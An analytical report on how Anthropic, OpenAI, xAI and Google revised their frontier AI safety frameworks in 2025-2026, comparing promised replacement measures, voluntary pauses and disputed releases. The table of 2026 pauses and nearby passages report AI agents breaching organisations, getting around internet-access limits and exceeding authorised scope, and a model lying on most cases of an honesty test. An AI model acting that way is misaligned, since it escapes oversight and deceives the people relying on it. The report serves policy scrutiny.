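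The law prohibits developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law itself. Employees must have reasonable cause to believe what they report, and can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

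The special protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Someone who trains models, as Coxon did, might not qualify, although California's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report illegal conduct. Neither law gives an employee a general right to take confidential documents to a journalist.

The European Union's whistleblower rules have covered violations of its AI Act since August 2026. They can protect someone who goes public, but usually only if the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent.

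These laws are better suited to exposing broken rules than to explaining why a company changed its safety policy. A developer that weakens its framework and publishes the new version with a justification has probably complied with California's requirements. An employee who knows that a rival's launch was the decisive reason may therefore have no violation to report, unless the published justification amounts to a materially false statement about the risks.

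## Did developers deliver what they promised in place of dropped commitments?

Employees who know why a company dropped a safety commitment often can't explain it publicly, but anyone can watch what the company does next. Developers often promise a replacement measure, such as a new kind of report. A developer that dropped a rule because it had found a better one should want to put the replacement in place, while one that only wanted to escape the old rule has little reason to do so once the criticism fades.

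This evidence has limits. A team that sincerely wanted the new measure may be too busy to build it, especially when its models are improving quickly. A company may also deliver because journalists are watching, because the law requires something similar, or because the measure takes little money or effort. Delivery is better evidence of learning when the measure took a lot of money or effort and few people would have noticed its absence.

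It helps to judge each replacement on both delivery and equivalence to the old commitment. A developer can deliver a replacement on time, late, partly or not at all, or outsiders may be unable to check. Equivalence is how far the replacement serves the same functions as the old commitment. A commitment can require the developer to act differently when a test goes badly, inform outsiders about the danger, and let them verify what the developer did. For example, a company that replaced a ban on releasing dangerous models with a monthly safety newsletter could publish every issue on time and still be free to release a dangerous model.

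### Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap

When Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in version 3.0, it promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals with target dates, a Risk Report every three to six months, and outside review of those reports in some circumstances. It called the Roadmap's goals "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and promised to grade its progress openly.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a dated log of changes to the Roadmap and archives the original wording of its former goals, so outsiders can compare each result with the target the company first set. The table shows the goals that were due, or that Anthropic had finished, by late November. Claude's Constitution is Anthropic's published description of the character and principles it wants its models to have.

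| Goal | Original target | What happened | Delivery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse how long to keep customers' data | 1 April 2026 | Finished the report on 29 March; set no further goal | On time |
| Choose and start "moonshot" security projects | 1 April 2026 | Recorded as done on 2 April | On time or a day late |
| Plan a highly secure research environment | 15 May 2026 | Moved to 30 September; done without most of the physical security work | Late, mostly complete |
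| Publish policy proposals for governments | 1 July 2026 | Recorded as done on 8 July | On time or up to a week late |
| Build a way to check which model produced an output | 30 September 2026 | Built a working prototype | On time |
| Uphold Claude's Constitution | 1 October 2026 | Retired the goal on 19 October | Partial |
| Find jailbreaks at least as well as outside participants do | 1 January 2027 | Finished on 6 October 2026 | Early |

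This is a good record, but some of the goals were easy. Anthropic had been highly confident of meeting both April goals, which only required it to write a report and choose some projects. A company that merely wanted to look diligent would probably have met them too.

The jailbreak goal was harder, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence in it. The company built an automated system to attack the filters that block answers about biological weapons, then compared its results with those of people competing for rewards in Anthropic's bug bounty programme. The system matched or beat the best human submission in all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of filters. It took a day or two, while the people took weeks or months.

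However, Anthropic judged that result itself, and its test was a little narrower than the goal. The goal covered chemical as well as biological weapons, and it referred to the participants' "collective" abilities, which might exceed those of the best single entrant on each question.

Ten days before the secure research environment was due, Anthropic postponed it by four and a half months to put more resources into a broad programme of security improvements, due in July 2027. In October it reported that it had built prototypes but had not focused on physical security. It then added the physical security of its data centres to the broader programme. This looks more like a choice between safety projects than neglect, though outsiders can't see how much extra work the broader programme received.

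The clearest shortfall is in Anthropic's goal on Claude's Constitution. Anthropic admitted that it had tested its arguments about alignment less extensively than it intended. It had also stopped routinely checking samples of training data against the Constitution, because the check found nothing that its existing reviews had missed. Anthropic plausibly learned that the check was redundant, and a later re-run again found nothing. But that doesn't explain why it did less testing than it intended. Anthropic had said it would "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it couldn't carry them out.

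An earlier amendment to the same goal was less conspicuous. Anthropic had planned to update the public Constitution within 90 days of changing the one it used internally. In July it said it had "clarified" this, so that the 90 days would begin when it deployed a model trained on the new text. If Anthropic changed the text on 1 January and deployed the model on 1 May, the deadline would move from 1 April to 30 July. Under Zhu's rules for coding revisions, this would be a material change to the trigger. Readers couldn't tell from the word "clarified" that the public might have to wait longer.

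Anthropic also kept one project but dropped its public deadline. After finishing the data report, it began a major effort to improve how it stores data for some future models, but decided that a deadline was unnecessary because internal processes would keep the work moving. It may be right, but outsiders can no longer tell whether the work is late.

### Risk Reports and outside review

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0 in February and another about six months later, in August, which was at the slow end of the range it had promised. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is detailed enough for critics to dispute particular steps in its reasoning. Its argument about misaligned models consists of eight numbered claims, starting with the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong, such as models recognising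 tests more often than it believes.

But Anthropic had other reasons to write these reports. Two weeks before version 3.0, it published a sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 to keep a promise it had made when it launched the previous model. Williams and Freund add that the information in Risk Reports broadly matches what companies are expected to provide to regulators under California's law and the EU Code. Anthropic would have had to do some of this work anyway, so publishing the reports is weaker evidence of why it dropped the old commitments.

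Outside review is more informative, because Anthropic said in February that its models did not yet require such review. METR nevertheless spent about eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It also read a private version of the August report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

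Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report, adds that METR thought the public version "overall understates" how much Anthropic's progress was speeding up. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR does not accept payment for its work, although AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic had let in reviewers who could embarrass it while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

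Anthropic also had the right to redact non-public information from the review. METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on redacted material, but could not publish its more detailed estimates. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show rivals how to go faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Commercial and safety reasons again support the same decision.

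*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic declared in a share-offering document that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research. It based this on the progress it expected, not on what its current models had done. METR's doubts may have influenced the decision, but an earlier draft of the document had already warned that Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies can also be sued for misleading investors in such a document, which gives them a strong incentive to disclose bad news whether or not anyone has reviewed their safety reports.

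The declaration makes the replacement measures more important. In version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic lists what it plans to do for models at this threshold.

| Planned measure | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Complete "moonshot" security projects | Two prototypes built |
| Test its own safeguards better than outside participants can | Done, by Anthropic's own assessment |
| Assess its models' alignment systematically | Assessments continue; Roadmap goal retired |
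| Record and monitor all critical AI development | Due 1 January 2027 |
| Submit Risk Reports to at least one outside expert | One section of the August report reviewed |

In the Roadmap, Anthropic expected to reach most of its goals by the time its systems could automate or dramatically speed up such research, which it thought plausible from early 2027. It declared the threshold met slightly earlier than that, before the monitoring was due. The next Risk Report, due by February 2027, should show whether Anthropic now treats outside review as a duty. Anthropic does not believe its newest released model has reached the threshold, though it calls that assessment uncertain. It might therefore argue that the duty begins with a later model.

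### Can these measures do the work of a pause?

Anthropic has delivered much of what it promised, but its new measures do a different job from the commitment it dropped.

| | Binds Anthropic to stop? | Informs outsiders? | Allows verification? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pause commitment | Yes, with an exception for reckless rivals | Mainly if Anthropic paused | Partly, since a release is visible but internal training is not |
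| Roadmap | No | Yes | Partly, though Anthropic grades itself |
| Risk Reports | No | Yes | Little, without outside review |
| Outside review | No | Yes | Yes, within the limits of access and redaction |

Anthropic could publish a Risk Report that found the danger unacceptably high and still release the model. If Anthropic relied on the argument that rivals' models were just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust would have to approve the report. This requirement is a real check, but it would not prevent the release if both approved the report.

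Williams and Freund think the Roadmap and Risk Reports partly compensate for the lost commitment, especially since the reports cover some models that Anthropic uses only internally. They also point out that a pause would have been a much more credible warning than a report, and might have prompted governments to act. thezvi regards version 3.0 as a plan that Anthropic can change whenever it likes, so the public has to rely mainly on trust.

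Anthropic also promised to make a significant effort to match any more effective protection a competitor adopts, provided the costs are comparable. This promise could bind the company more than the Roadmap does, but it is harder to assess because Anthropic decides what counts as more effective and comparable. If Anthropic never matches a competitor, outsiders won't know whether it ignored the promise or found nothing worth matching.

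### OpenAI's Safeguards Reports and persuasion

OpenAI's promises from April 2025 are harder to score because of their wording. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group would review the new Safeguards Reports before advising the company's leaders on whether to release a model. It also promised to keep publishing its "Preparedness findings" with each frontier release, but did not clearly promise to publish the Safeguards Reports themselves.

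Outsiders can check each release for the findings a developer promised to publish, but they usually can't check whether it wrote the internal reports it promised. When a release document includes a few pages on safeguards, readers can't tell whether those pages summarise a long internal report or replace it.

The reports could still influence decisions inside OpenAI. If the advisory group reads one and concludes the safeguards are too weak, it can recommend against release, although OpenAI's leaders make the final decision. Internal review wouldn't replace the firm promise of outside access that OpenAI dropped in the same revision, because it can't give the public an independent check. OpenAI was still rewriting its framework in early December 2026, and the safety cases it introduced in November may take over the reports' role.

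When OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework, it offered its investigations into misuse as one of the replacement measures. It described these investigations as "ongoing", so it could keep this promise by continuing what it already did, without adding any protection.

OpenAI's customers must follow the limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and the investigations can inform the public about influence campaigns after they have started. But on the equivalence scale, neither these measures nor the Model Spec replaces OpenAI's old duty to test for persuasion before release. OpenAI did not restore that duty when it revised the Model Spec in October 2026.

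### xAI's numerical limit

xAI had said that it planned to add numerical thresholds to its framework. In June 2026, however, it removed one that it already had. Zhu found that the company had replaced its numerical limit on model dishonesty with a qualitative criterion. On dishonesty, at least, xAI moved in the opposite direction from its plan. Zhu also counted ten new commitments in that version, and xAI could have kept part of its promise if any of them set a number for another danger.

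The new criterion is a poor substitute because it doesn't give outsiders a number to test. If a developer promises that a model will lie in fewer than half of the cases in a public test, any researcher with access to the model can run the test and check the result against the promise. If the promise is only that dishonesty will be acceptably low, the developer can respond to the same result by saying it considers that level acceptable. This doesn't show whether xAI met its limit while it was in force.

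xAI might have had a good reason for the change, since a model can do well on one test of honesty and still deceive people elsewhere. But a developer that had learned this could have kept the number and added a broader criterion. It could also have explained its decision, and xAI published no account of the revision. The change is moderate evidence against the idea that xAI was working towards stricter rules, but it doesn't separate commercial pressure from legal alignment, simplification or a loss of interest in the original plan.

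### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and within months both it and OpenAI had paused some of their work. Anthropic described its summer pause in an August post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, and OpenAI described its own in *Path to Astra*. The later cases in the table come from *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026), *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), and Eadicicco and Mathur.

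| Period | What the developer held back | What came before |
|---|---|---|
| Summer | Anthropic halted external tests of hacking ability and paused some higher-risk training for several weeks | Its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests |
| August | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July |
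| September | OpenAI paused training and tool use for its most capable models, then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | An agent in training had got around limits on internet access; GPT-6.1 Astra did not reliably stay within its authorised scope |
| November | Anthropic stopped the general release of new advanced models and moved its next training run from November to January | No incident prompted the training delay, according to Dario Amodei |

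Amodei called the delay of at least six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, for example, a six-week delay would halve its lead.

A company that cared only about revenue might still pause after a public breach, because another attack could cost it more than a short delay would. The summer pauses therefore show that both companies thought avoiding another incident was worth several weeks of work, but they don't show how much of the companies' concern was for the public.

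The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence about OpenAI's priorities because the company based it on internal test results. The public would not have known about those results if OpenAI had released the model and said nothing. But the company made the decision soon after a new incident, when it had good reason to expect blame for any further failure.

Anthropic's delay in November is even more informative, if Amodei is right that no incident or credible concern about one prompted it. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, and it then moved more than 100 others, including senior team leaders. It also reported finding and fixing more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Good publicity alone would hardly justify taking so many people off work that earns revenue.

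Anthropic did have an audience for its measures, though. METR had reported that month that the company was speeding up while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Amodei was also campaigning for laws to control the pace of AI development, and he presented Anthropic's measures as first steps towards following such laws voluntarily. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still rejected stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argued that developers should slow down enough to make it safe. Delaying one training run fits both that position and version 3.1 of Anthropic's policy, in which the company made clear that it remained free to pause.

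These pauses weaken the claim that Anthropic dropped its commitment because it would never accept a delay, but they don't show that the commitment was unnecessary. Under a binding rule, outsiders could have pointed to a missing safeguard and asked why training had continued. When pauses are voluntary, outsiders see when the company stops, but not when it considers stopping and carries on. Anthropic may have to choose between pausing and continuing in January, if its safeguards still fall short of the new standard and its rivals have kept training.

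## Are the policies followed in practice or adopted for show?

Anthropic's delay in November went further than its policy required. A developer can also do less than its policy requires, a gap that sociologists call decoupling. If a company was already ignoring a clause, it didn't learn much from applying it or lose much business by obeying it, so embarrassment or legal risk would better explain why the company dropped it.

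### Policies that companies announced and never used

*Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) credits John Meyer and Brian Rowan with proposing, in 1977, that organisations often adopt formal policies to satisfy outsiders while their staff carry on much as before. Meyer and Rowan had studied schools, where official standards seemed to meet the demands of governments and communities but had little to do with everyday teaching. Nils Brunsson later used the term "organised hypocrisy" for the way an organisation copes with conflicting demands by saying what some people want to hear and doing what others want.

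Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell distinguish two gaps. If a developer promises to test every model and skips one, there is a gap between its policy and its practice. If it tests every model with tests that can't detect the danger, it has kept its promise, but there is still a gap between its practice and the policy's goal.

Some of the best measurements of the first gap come from executive pay. In the 1980s, investors pressed large American companies to hold their managers to account. Many announced long-term incentive plans, which pay a chief executive in shares or cash only if the company meets profit goals over several years. *The Symbolic Management of Stockholders* (Westphal and Zajac, 1998) followed 408 companies and found that they announced 197 new plans between 1985 and 1991 but never granted an award under 102 of them.

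Investors rewarded the announcement anyway. The table shows how much more the companies' shares gained over two days than similar shares did. It separates companies that told shareholders the plan would align the chief executive's interests with theirs from those that did not.

| | Plans the company used | Plans it never used |
|---|---|---|
| All plans | 1.85% | 2.13% |
| Explained as aligning interests | 2.15% | 2.83% |
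| Not explained that way | 1.44% | 1.37% |

The gains had not faded a year later. Companies with unused plans were also less likely than companies without a plan to separate the roles of board chair and chief executive, or to raise the share of outsiders on the board. The unused plans seem to have replaced reforms that would have limited the chief executive's power. Westphal and Zajac allowed for how much control the board already had, but a chief executive powerful enough to leave a plan unused might also have been powerful enough to block the reforms.

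Share buybacks followed a similar pattern. A buyback plan authorises a company to buy its own shares but sets no schedule. In their 2001 study of 412 companies, Westphal and Zajac counted 544 plans between September 1986 and December 1990. On average, companies bought only 9% of the available shares in a year. They bought less when the chief executive had more power over the board, when their directors also sat on the boards of companies that had not carried out their own plans, and when they had previously adopted a pay plan without using it.

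Any one of these companies might have had a good reason to stop buying, such as a lawsuit or a price war, but it would be odd for such reasons to arise mostly at companies with powerful chief executives. The pattern across hundreds of companies is therefore evidence of motive that no single case could provide. Nobody could run the same test on safety frameworks, because only twelve developers have published one.

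*Substance and Symbolism in CEOs' Long-Term Incentive Plans* (Westphal and Zajac, 1994), a study of 570 corporations, suggests a rougher test. It found that companies which adopted pay plans early were more likely to intend to use them, while later adopters may have mainly wanted to look legitimate. If safety frameworks work the same way, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind should follow theirs more faithfully than the developers that promised in Seoul to publish frameworks and did so in early 2025. But a framework contains dozens of commitments, and a developer can take most of them seriously while adopting one for show.

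### Show or structural secrecy?

Diane Vaughan's idea of structural secrecy is that specialists can't see everything the rest of their organisation has done. It explains some of the same evidence without assuming that anyone adopted the policies for show.

Zhu uses the two theories to interpret which changes developers left out of their accounts. If a company publishes its policy for show, it should describe good news clearly and bad news vaguely or not at all. Structural secrecy also predicts gaps, but these should depend on who wrote the account and what that person knew, not on whether a change looks bad. The table compares these predictions with Zhu's counts, some of which require simple arithmetic.

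| Prediction | Theory | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Weakenings are less visible than strengthenings | Decoupling | Yes on the strict reading (70% silent against 52%); no clear difference on the lenient one (33% against 30%) |
| New commitments are the most visible of all | Decoupling | No on the strict reading (62% silent); slightly on the lenient one (27%) |
| Visibility depends on the subject | Structural secrecy | Perhaps: on the strict reading, from 46% silent for what a developer tests to 78% for governance |
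| Accounts give the theme of a revision but miss individual clauses | Structural secrecy | Yes, for about a third of all changes |

Zhu concludes that the first result fits decoupling and the last fits structural secrecy. The case for decoupling is weaker, since it depends on counting a vague mention as silence. New commitments also fit decoupling poorly, because they are the easiest changes to boast about, yet developers did not fully identify most of them. The differences between subjects are only suggestive, because Zhu did not test them and some of the nine categories would differ by chance.

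The theories are also harder to separate than they appear in the table. If changelog writers favour the measures they designed, strengthened commitments will be more visible than loosened ones even though nobody was trying to impress anyone. To tell the theories apart, an outsider would need to know whether the person who loosened a clause told the changelog writer, and whether the writer then left it out.

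A more basic problem is that these counts don't measure whether developers follow their policies. Zhu compares a developer's policy with its announcement, which are both public documents, while Meyer and Rowan were interested in the gap between public documents and what people do. A company could follow its policy or ignore it, regardless of how accurately it describes the changes.

### Three disputed releases

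Comparing policies with particular releases gives more direct evidence. The Midas Project, a non-profit that logs changes to AI companies' policies, has accused three developers of not following their own frameworks. Gallagher sets out its case and the companies' replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

| Release | The rule | What happened | The company's reply |
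|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Grok Code Fast 1, August 2025 | Do not deploy a model that lies more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty | The model scored 71.9% | The model was for coding, so the limit did not apply |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Add safeguards against misalignment to a model with High cybersecurity ability | OpenAI acknowledged that its measures might not appear to meet the required standard | The wording was ambiguous, and the rule was meant only for models that can also work autonomously over long periods |
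| Google's updated Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Run new evaluations after a "material increase in performance" | The score on a reasoning test rose from Gemini 3 Pro's 31.1% to 84.6% | Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied; Google had also done additional ones |

xAI's case looks the most like a breach. It released the model a week after publishing the limit, so it can hardly have forgotten the rule or found it outdated. There is something to its reply, since people don't usually ask a coding assistant the kind of question that tempts a model to lie. Gallagher answers that losing control is arguably a greater danger with models that carry out tasks by themselves, as coding models increasingly do.

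The policy's wording doesn't support xAI much either. In the December 2025 version, which Zhu quotes, the sentence containing the limit refers to "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding. If xAI thought the rule was too broad, it could have added an exception then, but it left the limit unchanged.

xAI's next example is a case of the second gap. Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49% on the same test, just inside the limit. The company had followed its rule, but the rule allowed a model to lie in almost half of the test's cases.

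OpenAI defended itself by reading its policy to require the misalignment safeguards only for a model with both High cybersecurity ability and long-range autonomy. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Under that reading, it could hardly ever establish that the safeguards were required, so uncertainty favoured release. In May 2025, by contrast, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

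Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler both concluded that the wording was unambiguous. OpenAI disclosed the possible mismatch itself, which a company concerned only with appearances would have avoided. But it did so on page 29 of its safety report, after writing in the introduction that it was "activating associated safeguards".

The charge against Google is the hardest to assess. Its first reply misses the point of the rule, which depends on how much performance has improved, not on which model is running. Deep Think lets a model reason for longer, which can make an old model much more capable. Google's second reply is better, because if it did run additional evaluations before the launch, it may have kept its promise to evaluate and only failed to publish the results.

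A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own safety documentation. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. If so, Google's first reply was wrong as well as irrelevant, and people used a new frontier model for seven days while Google cited an evaluation of the old one. The timing makes this plausible but doesn't prove it.

Each of the three companies argued that it had complied with its framework, either by reading an exception or a condition into the rule or by describing the model in a way that kept the rule from applying. Westphal and Zajac mention this subtler form of decoupling, in which an organisation acts against the spirit of a policy while perhaps keeping to its letter. This is especially easy for AI developers because they both write and interpret the rules. As Gallagher points out, no independent body can settle a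 dispute over compliance before a model ships.

We can't tell from these cases how often developers break their rules, because watchdogs look for suspected failures and companies rarely publicize routine compliance. Westphal and Zajac, by contrast, counted both used and unused pay plans, so they could report that 102 of 197 went unused. The cases also give mixed support to the idea that late adopters are the least sincere. xAI fits it well, having published a draft made up largely of placeholders in February 2025 and a fuller version six months after its own deadline. But the cases also include OpenAI and Google, which were among the first to publish frameworks.

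### Anthropic's two documents

A company can also reduce the risk of being caught in a breach by choosing which document it is legally bound to follow. Anthropic had supported SB 53, the California law that requires large developers to follow a published framework, and it already had a well-known one. But on 19 December 2025, two weeks before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law.

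Gallagher describes the result as a voluntary policy with detailed commitments that aren't legally enforceable, alongside an enforceable compliance framework that is vague and discretionary. In her account, the framework defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had followed it, because Anthropic designed it to be easy to comply with. In Bromley and Powell's terms, Anthropic would have closed the gap between policy and practice by writing a policy that requires little, and the audit would not detect the gap between practice and goal.

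There is a reasonable case for keeping a company's voluntary safety policy separate from the document the law requires. If a company can be fined for breaking any sentence in its safety policy, its lawyers will want to remove the ambitious ones. A separate legal document lets the company promise more in public than it would be willing to defend in court. The law's requirements may also need to be general. Gallagher cites the analyst Dean Ball, who sees it as a strength of SB 53 that it doesn't prescribe the content of frameworks, because the technology changes too quickly for policymakers to set the best standards. Anthropic says it wants its voluntary policy to focus on the most important measures.

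The first of these arguments would be more convincing if the voluntary policy had stayed ambitious. Anthropic dropped its pause commitments from that policy about two months after publishing the compliance framework, so keeping them out of the law's reach was not enough to preserve them. The separate framework also makes fear of fines under SB 53 a weaker explanation for version 3.0, since Anthropic already had a document for complying with that law.

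Drake Thomas's recollections suggest a more ordinary reason for the split. If he is right that staff could see near-final drafts of version 3.0 by late November, Anthropic was already rewriting its voluntary policy when it needed a legal framework. Few companies would choose to submit a text they were about to replace. That would explain the timing in December, but not why Anthropic has kept two documents since.

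The two documents are connected, and Anthropic has tended to update the legal one soon after the voluntary one. According to the changelog that Zhu reproduces, Anthropic revised the risk tiers in its legal compliance framework six days after it published version 3.0 of its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. It changed its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons in the voluntary policy on 26 May and in the legal framework on 8 June. In July it revised the threshold for automated AI research in the voluntary policy, then updated the legal framework sixteen days later "to align" with it.

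So the law holds Anthropic to definitions that resemble those in its voluntary policy, which counts against the harshest version of Gallagher's criticism. But the legally binding text has followed the voluntary one each time. The law doesn't keep the thresholds fixed while Anthropic reconsiders them, because the company can change both texts within a few weeks if it publishes the new legal text with a justification.

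### Can a weaker policy be more honest?

When practice falls short of policy, a company can close the gap by improving its practice or by weakening its policy. Anthropic's review of its first year under the Responsible Scaling Policy contains examples of both. Anthropic listed four ways it had failed, or might have failed, to follow its rules exactly.

| Shortfall | How Anthropic responded |
|---|---|
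| It finished a round of tests three days late | Changed the policy: six months between rounds instead of three |
| It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy, which arguably required an update to the policy | Changed the policy: removed the ambiguity |
| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities | Changed its practice: began tracking such omissions |
| It had not designed one set of tests to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Changed the policy: added a note about the problem |

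In three of the four cases, Anthropic's changes brought its policy closer to what the company was doing, though the new policy was looser in places. A company that weakens a promise it isn't keeping at least stops misleading people about it, as Adler conceded in OpenAI's case. This complicates the usual criticism of AI developers, which treats weakening a promise and failing to keep it as signs of the same bad faith.

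Suppose a developer promises to test its models every three months but actually tests them every five, and then changes the promise to six months. The change doesn't immediately make anyone less safe, and the developer goes from breaking its policy to exceeding it. If it later starts testing only every six months, it will still be following the new policy, but dangerous abilities may go unnoticed for a month longer than when it was breaking the old one.

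Changing the text also hurts outsiders, because the company no longer has any missed tests to explain. This is true even if the old promise was never realistic, because the embarrassment of falling short can push a company to do better.

But the pay studies suggest that unused pay plans helped companies avoid stronger reforms. A strict safety policy that nobody follows could likewise persuade lawmakers that they don't need to act, while an openly weak policy would be less likely to mislead them. Westphal now applies the idea of decoupling to corporate social responsibility, and argues in *The Systemic Symbolic Management of Corporate Purpose and Social Responsibility* that scholars may have underestimated how common it is there. So far, though, safety frameworks have not stopped lawmakers from acting. California and the EU built their rules around the frameworks, although they let the companies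 decide most of the content.

How faithfully a company follows a policy is therefore a poor measure of how good the policy is, but a more useful clue to why the company revised it. If a developer was already failing to meet a clause before loosening it, the wish to avoid a visible breach was probably one of its reasons. Anthropic's disclosure that it ran tests late supports this explanation for its change to the testing interval. No comparable evidence exists for its pause commitment, because the company hadn't publicly reached a point where the commitment required it to stop.

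### When empty promises become binding

People may adopt a policy for show and later find that they have to follow it, so a study done too soon after adoption can be misleading.

Employees are one reason a company might follow its published safety policy. The company has to hire people to run the policy, and they may take it more seriously than the executives who approved it. Anthropic has given its staff ways to report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and in 2026 it added a way to ask informally about possible violations. Holden Karnofsky credits the policy with getting many teams to help protect Anthropic's models against jailbreaks, an effect that a policy adopted only for show would not have had.

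Courts could indirectly give a voluntary policy legal force. Anthropic declared in its share-offering document, which investors can sue over, that it had reached the threshold for AI-driven research defined in its voluntary policy. It now has a strong legal reason to apply that definition carefully, although no safety law requires it to.

Under SB 53, regulators can penalize a developer up to $1 million per violation for breaking its own published framework. The penalty is small for companies this large, but the law makes a breach a legal matter.

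The executive pay plans suggest that a policy left unused at first may stay unused. Westphal and Zajac looked for companies that began granting awards some time after adopting a plan and found none. Nobody outside those companies could force them to use an idle plan, but a state attorney general can now take an AI developer to court over its framework.

That power may also give developers a reason to remove the clauses that are easiest to enforce. xAI's framework still included a numerical limit on dishonesty when SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. From then on, another release like Grok Code Fast 1 could have exposed the company to a penalty as well as criticism, with a test score as proof of the breach. xAI removed the number on 30 June without giving a reason. The law is only a possible explanation, but it could explain the change even if xAI had learned nothing new about honesty tests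 and faced no pressure from a rival.

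## Which drivers do watchdogs and researchers think dominate?

Most people who closely follow safety frameworks agree that competition helped weaken them. They disagree about whether it pushed companies to abandon good rules or exposed faults the rules already had.

The Midas Project attributes the changes mainly to competition. Gallagher concludes from the cases on its Watchtower dashboard that companies seem to set safety commitments aside when they conflict with shipping a model. She thinks this was predictable rather than the fault of negligent staff, because companies write their own rules and judge their own compliance, and any company that slows down loses ground to rivals that don't.

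Her evidence about motive comes mainly from two people at Anthropic, Jared Kaplan, who spoke of competitors "blazing ahead", and Holden Karnofsky, who admitted feeling pressure to declare dangerous capabilities absent. But Karnofsky's admission also supports the learning explanation. A rule that tempts a company to understate what its models can do is bad for safety, and a company that noticed the temptation would have learned that the rule had this flaw. In their analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund list this perverse incentive among Anthropic's justifications for the change.

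The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz largely shares Gallagher's view. When newspapers reported that Anthropic had retreated from its safety commitments because of competition, he thought they left a lot out but weren't wrong. He also gives a more charitable version, in which Anthropic went first so that others would follow, nobody did, and the company admitted the plan had failed. The claim that nobody followed is too strong if it refers to written policies, since METR found that other developers' frameworks also had conditions for halting development. It is more defensible if it means that no rival accepted a pause that would set it back because Anthropic had promised one.

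### Did events confirm the 2024 prediction?

In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that policies like Anthropic's "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient". As Gallagher summarises their argument, the investors and suppliers of computing power who pay for training runs that cost billions won't tolerate safety commitments that reduce their returns. Even a company founded to pursue safety therefore has to behave like a profit maximiser to stay among the leaders.

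Anthropic dropped its pause commitment nineteen months later. Hermle and Leicht deserve some credit, because they made their prediction while many people still believed the policy would bind the company. But people who expected companies to learn from their policies had also predicted revisions. Two months before the prediction, Anthropic wrote in *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) that it expected "to learn a great deal" and was already working on a new version of the policy.

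Some supporters of voluntary commitments had even planned for cases where a company would abandon them. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted earlier advocacy that suggested an "escape clause", which would let a company stop following its commitments if someone who wasn't following them came close to building more capable models. METR had drafted more detailed wording for such a clause. Supporters and sceptics thus both expected that a company might loosen its rules when a rival caught up, but supporters saw this as a sensible exception, while sceptics saw it as proof that the rules were empty.

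An outcome that both theories predict is weak evidence for one over the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that in 2024 a major loosening within two years was 90% likely under the profit theory and 70% likely under the learning theory. A reader who considered the theories equally likely and then saw the loosening should raise the probability of the profit theory only from 50% to 56%.

Hermle and Leicht's theory is easier to test where its predictions differ from those of the learning explanation. If investors caused the change, there should be signs that they objected to the pause commitment, but Gallagher cites none. The theory also implies that companies will discard other expensive rules, but Anthropic kept its expensive ASL-3 protections, and OpenAI held back training in August 2026 as Astra approached the Critical threshold.

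"Easily" is debatable too. An Anthropic spokesperson told Obsolete in 2025 that it was wrong to say the company could update its policy at any time. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer had to propose a change, and the board had to approve it after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Version 3.0 also took about a year of internal work and lost Anthropic some of its supporters' trust. However, nobody outside the company could have stopped the change, and Anthropic went ahead even though it expected criticism.

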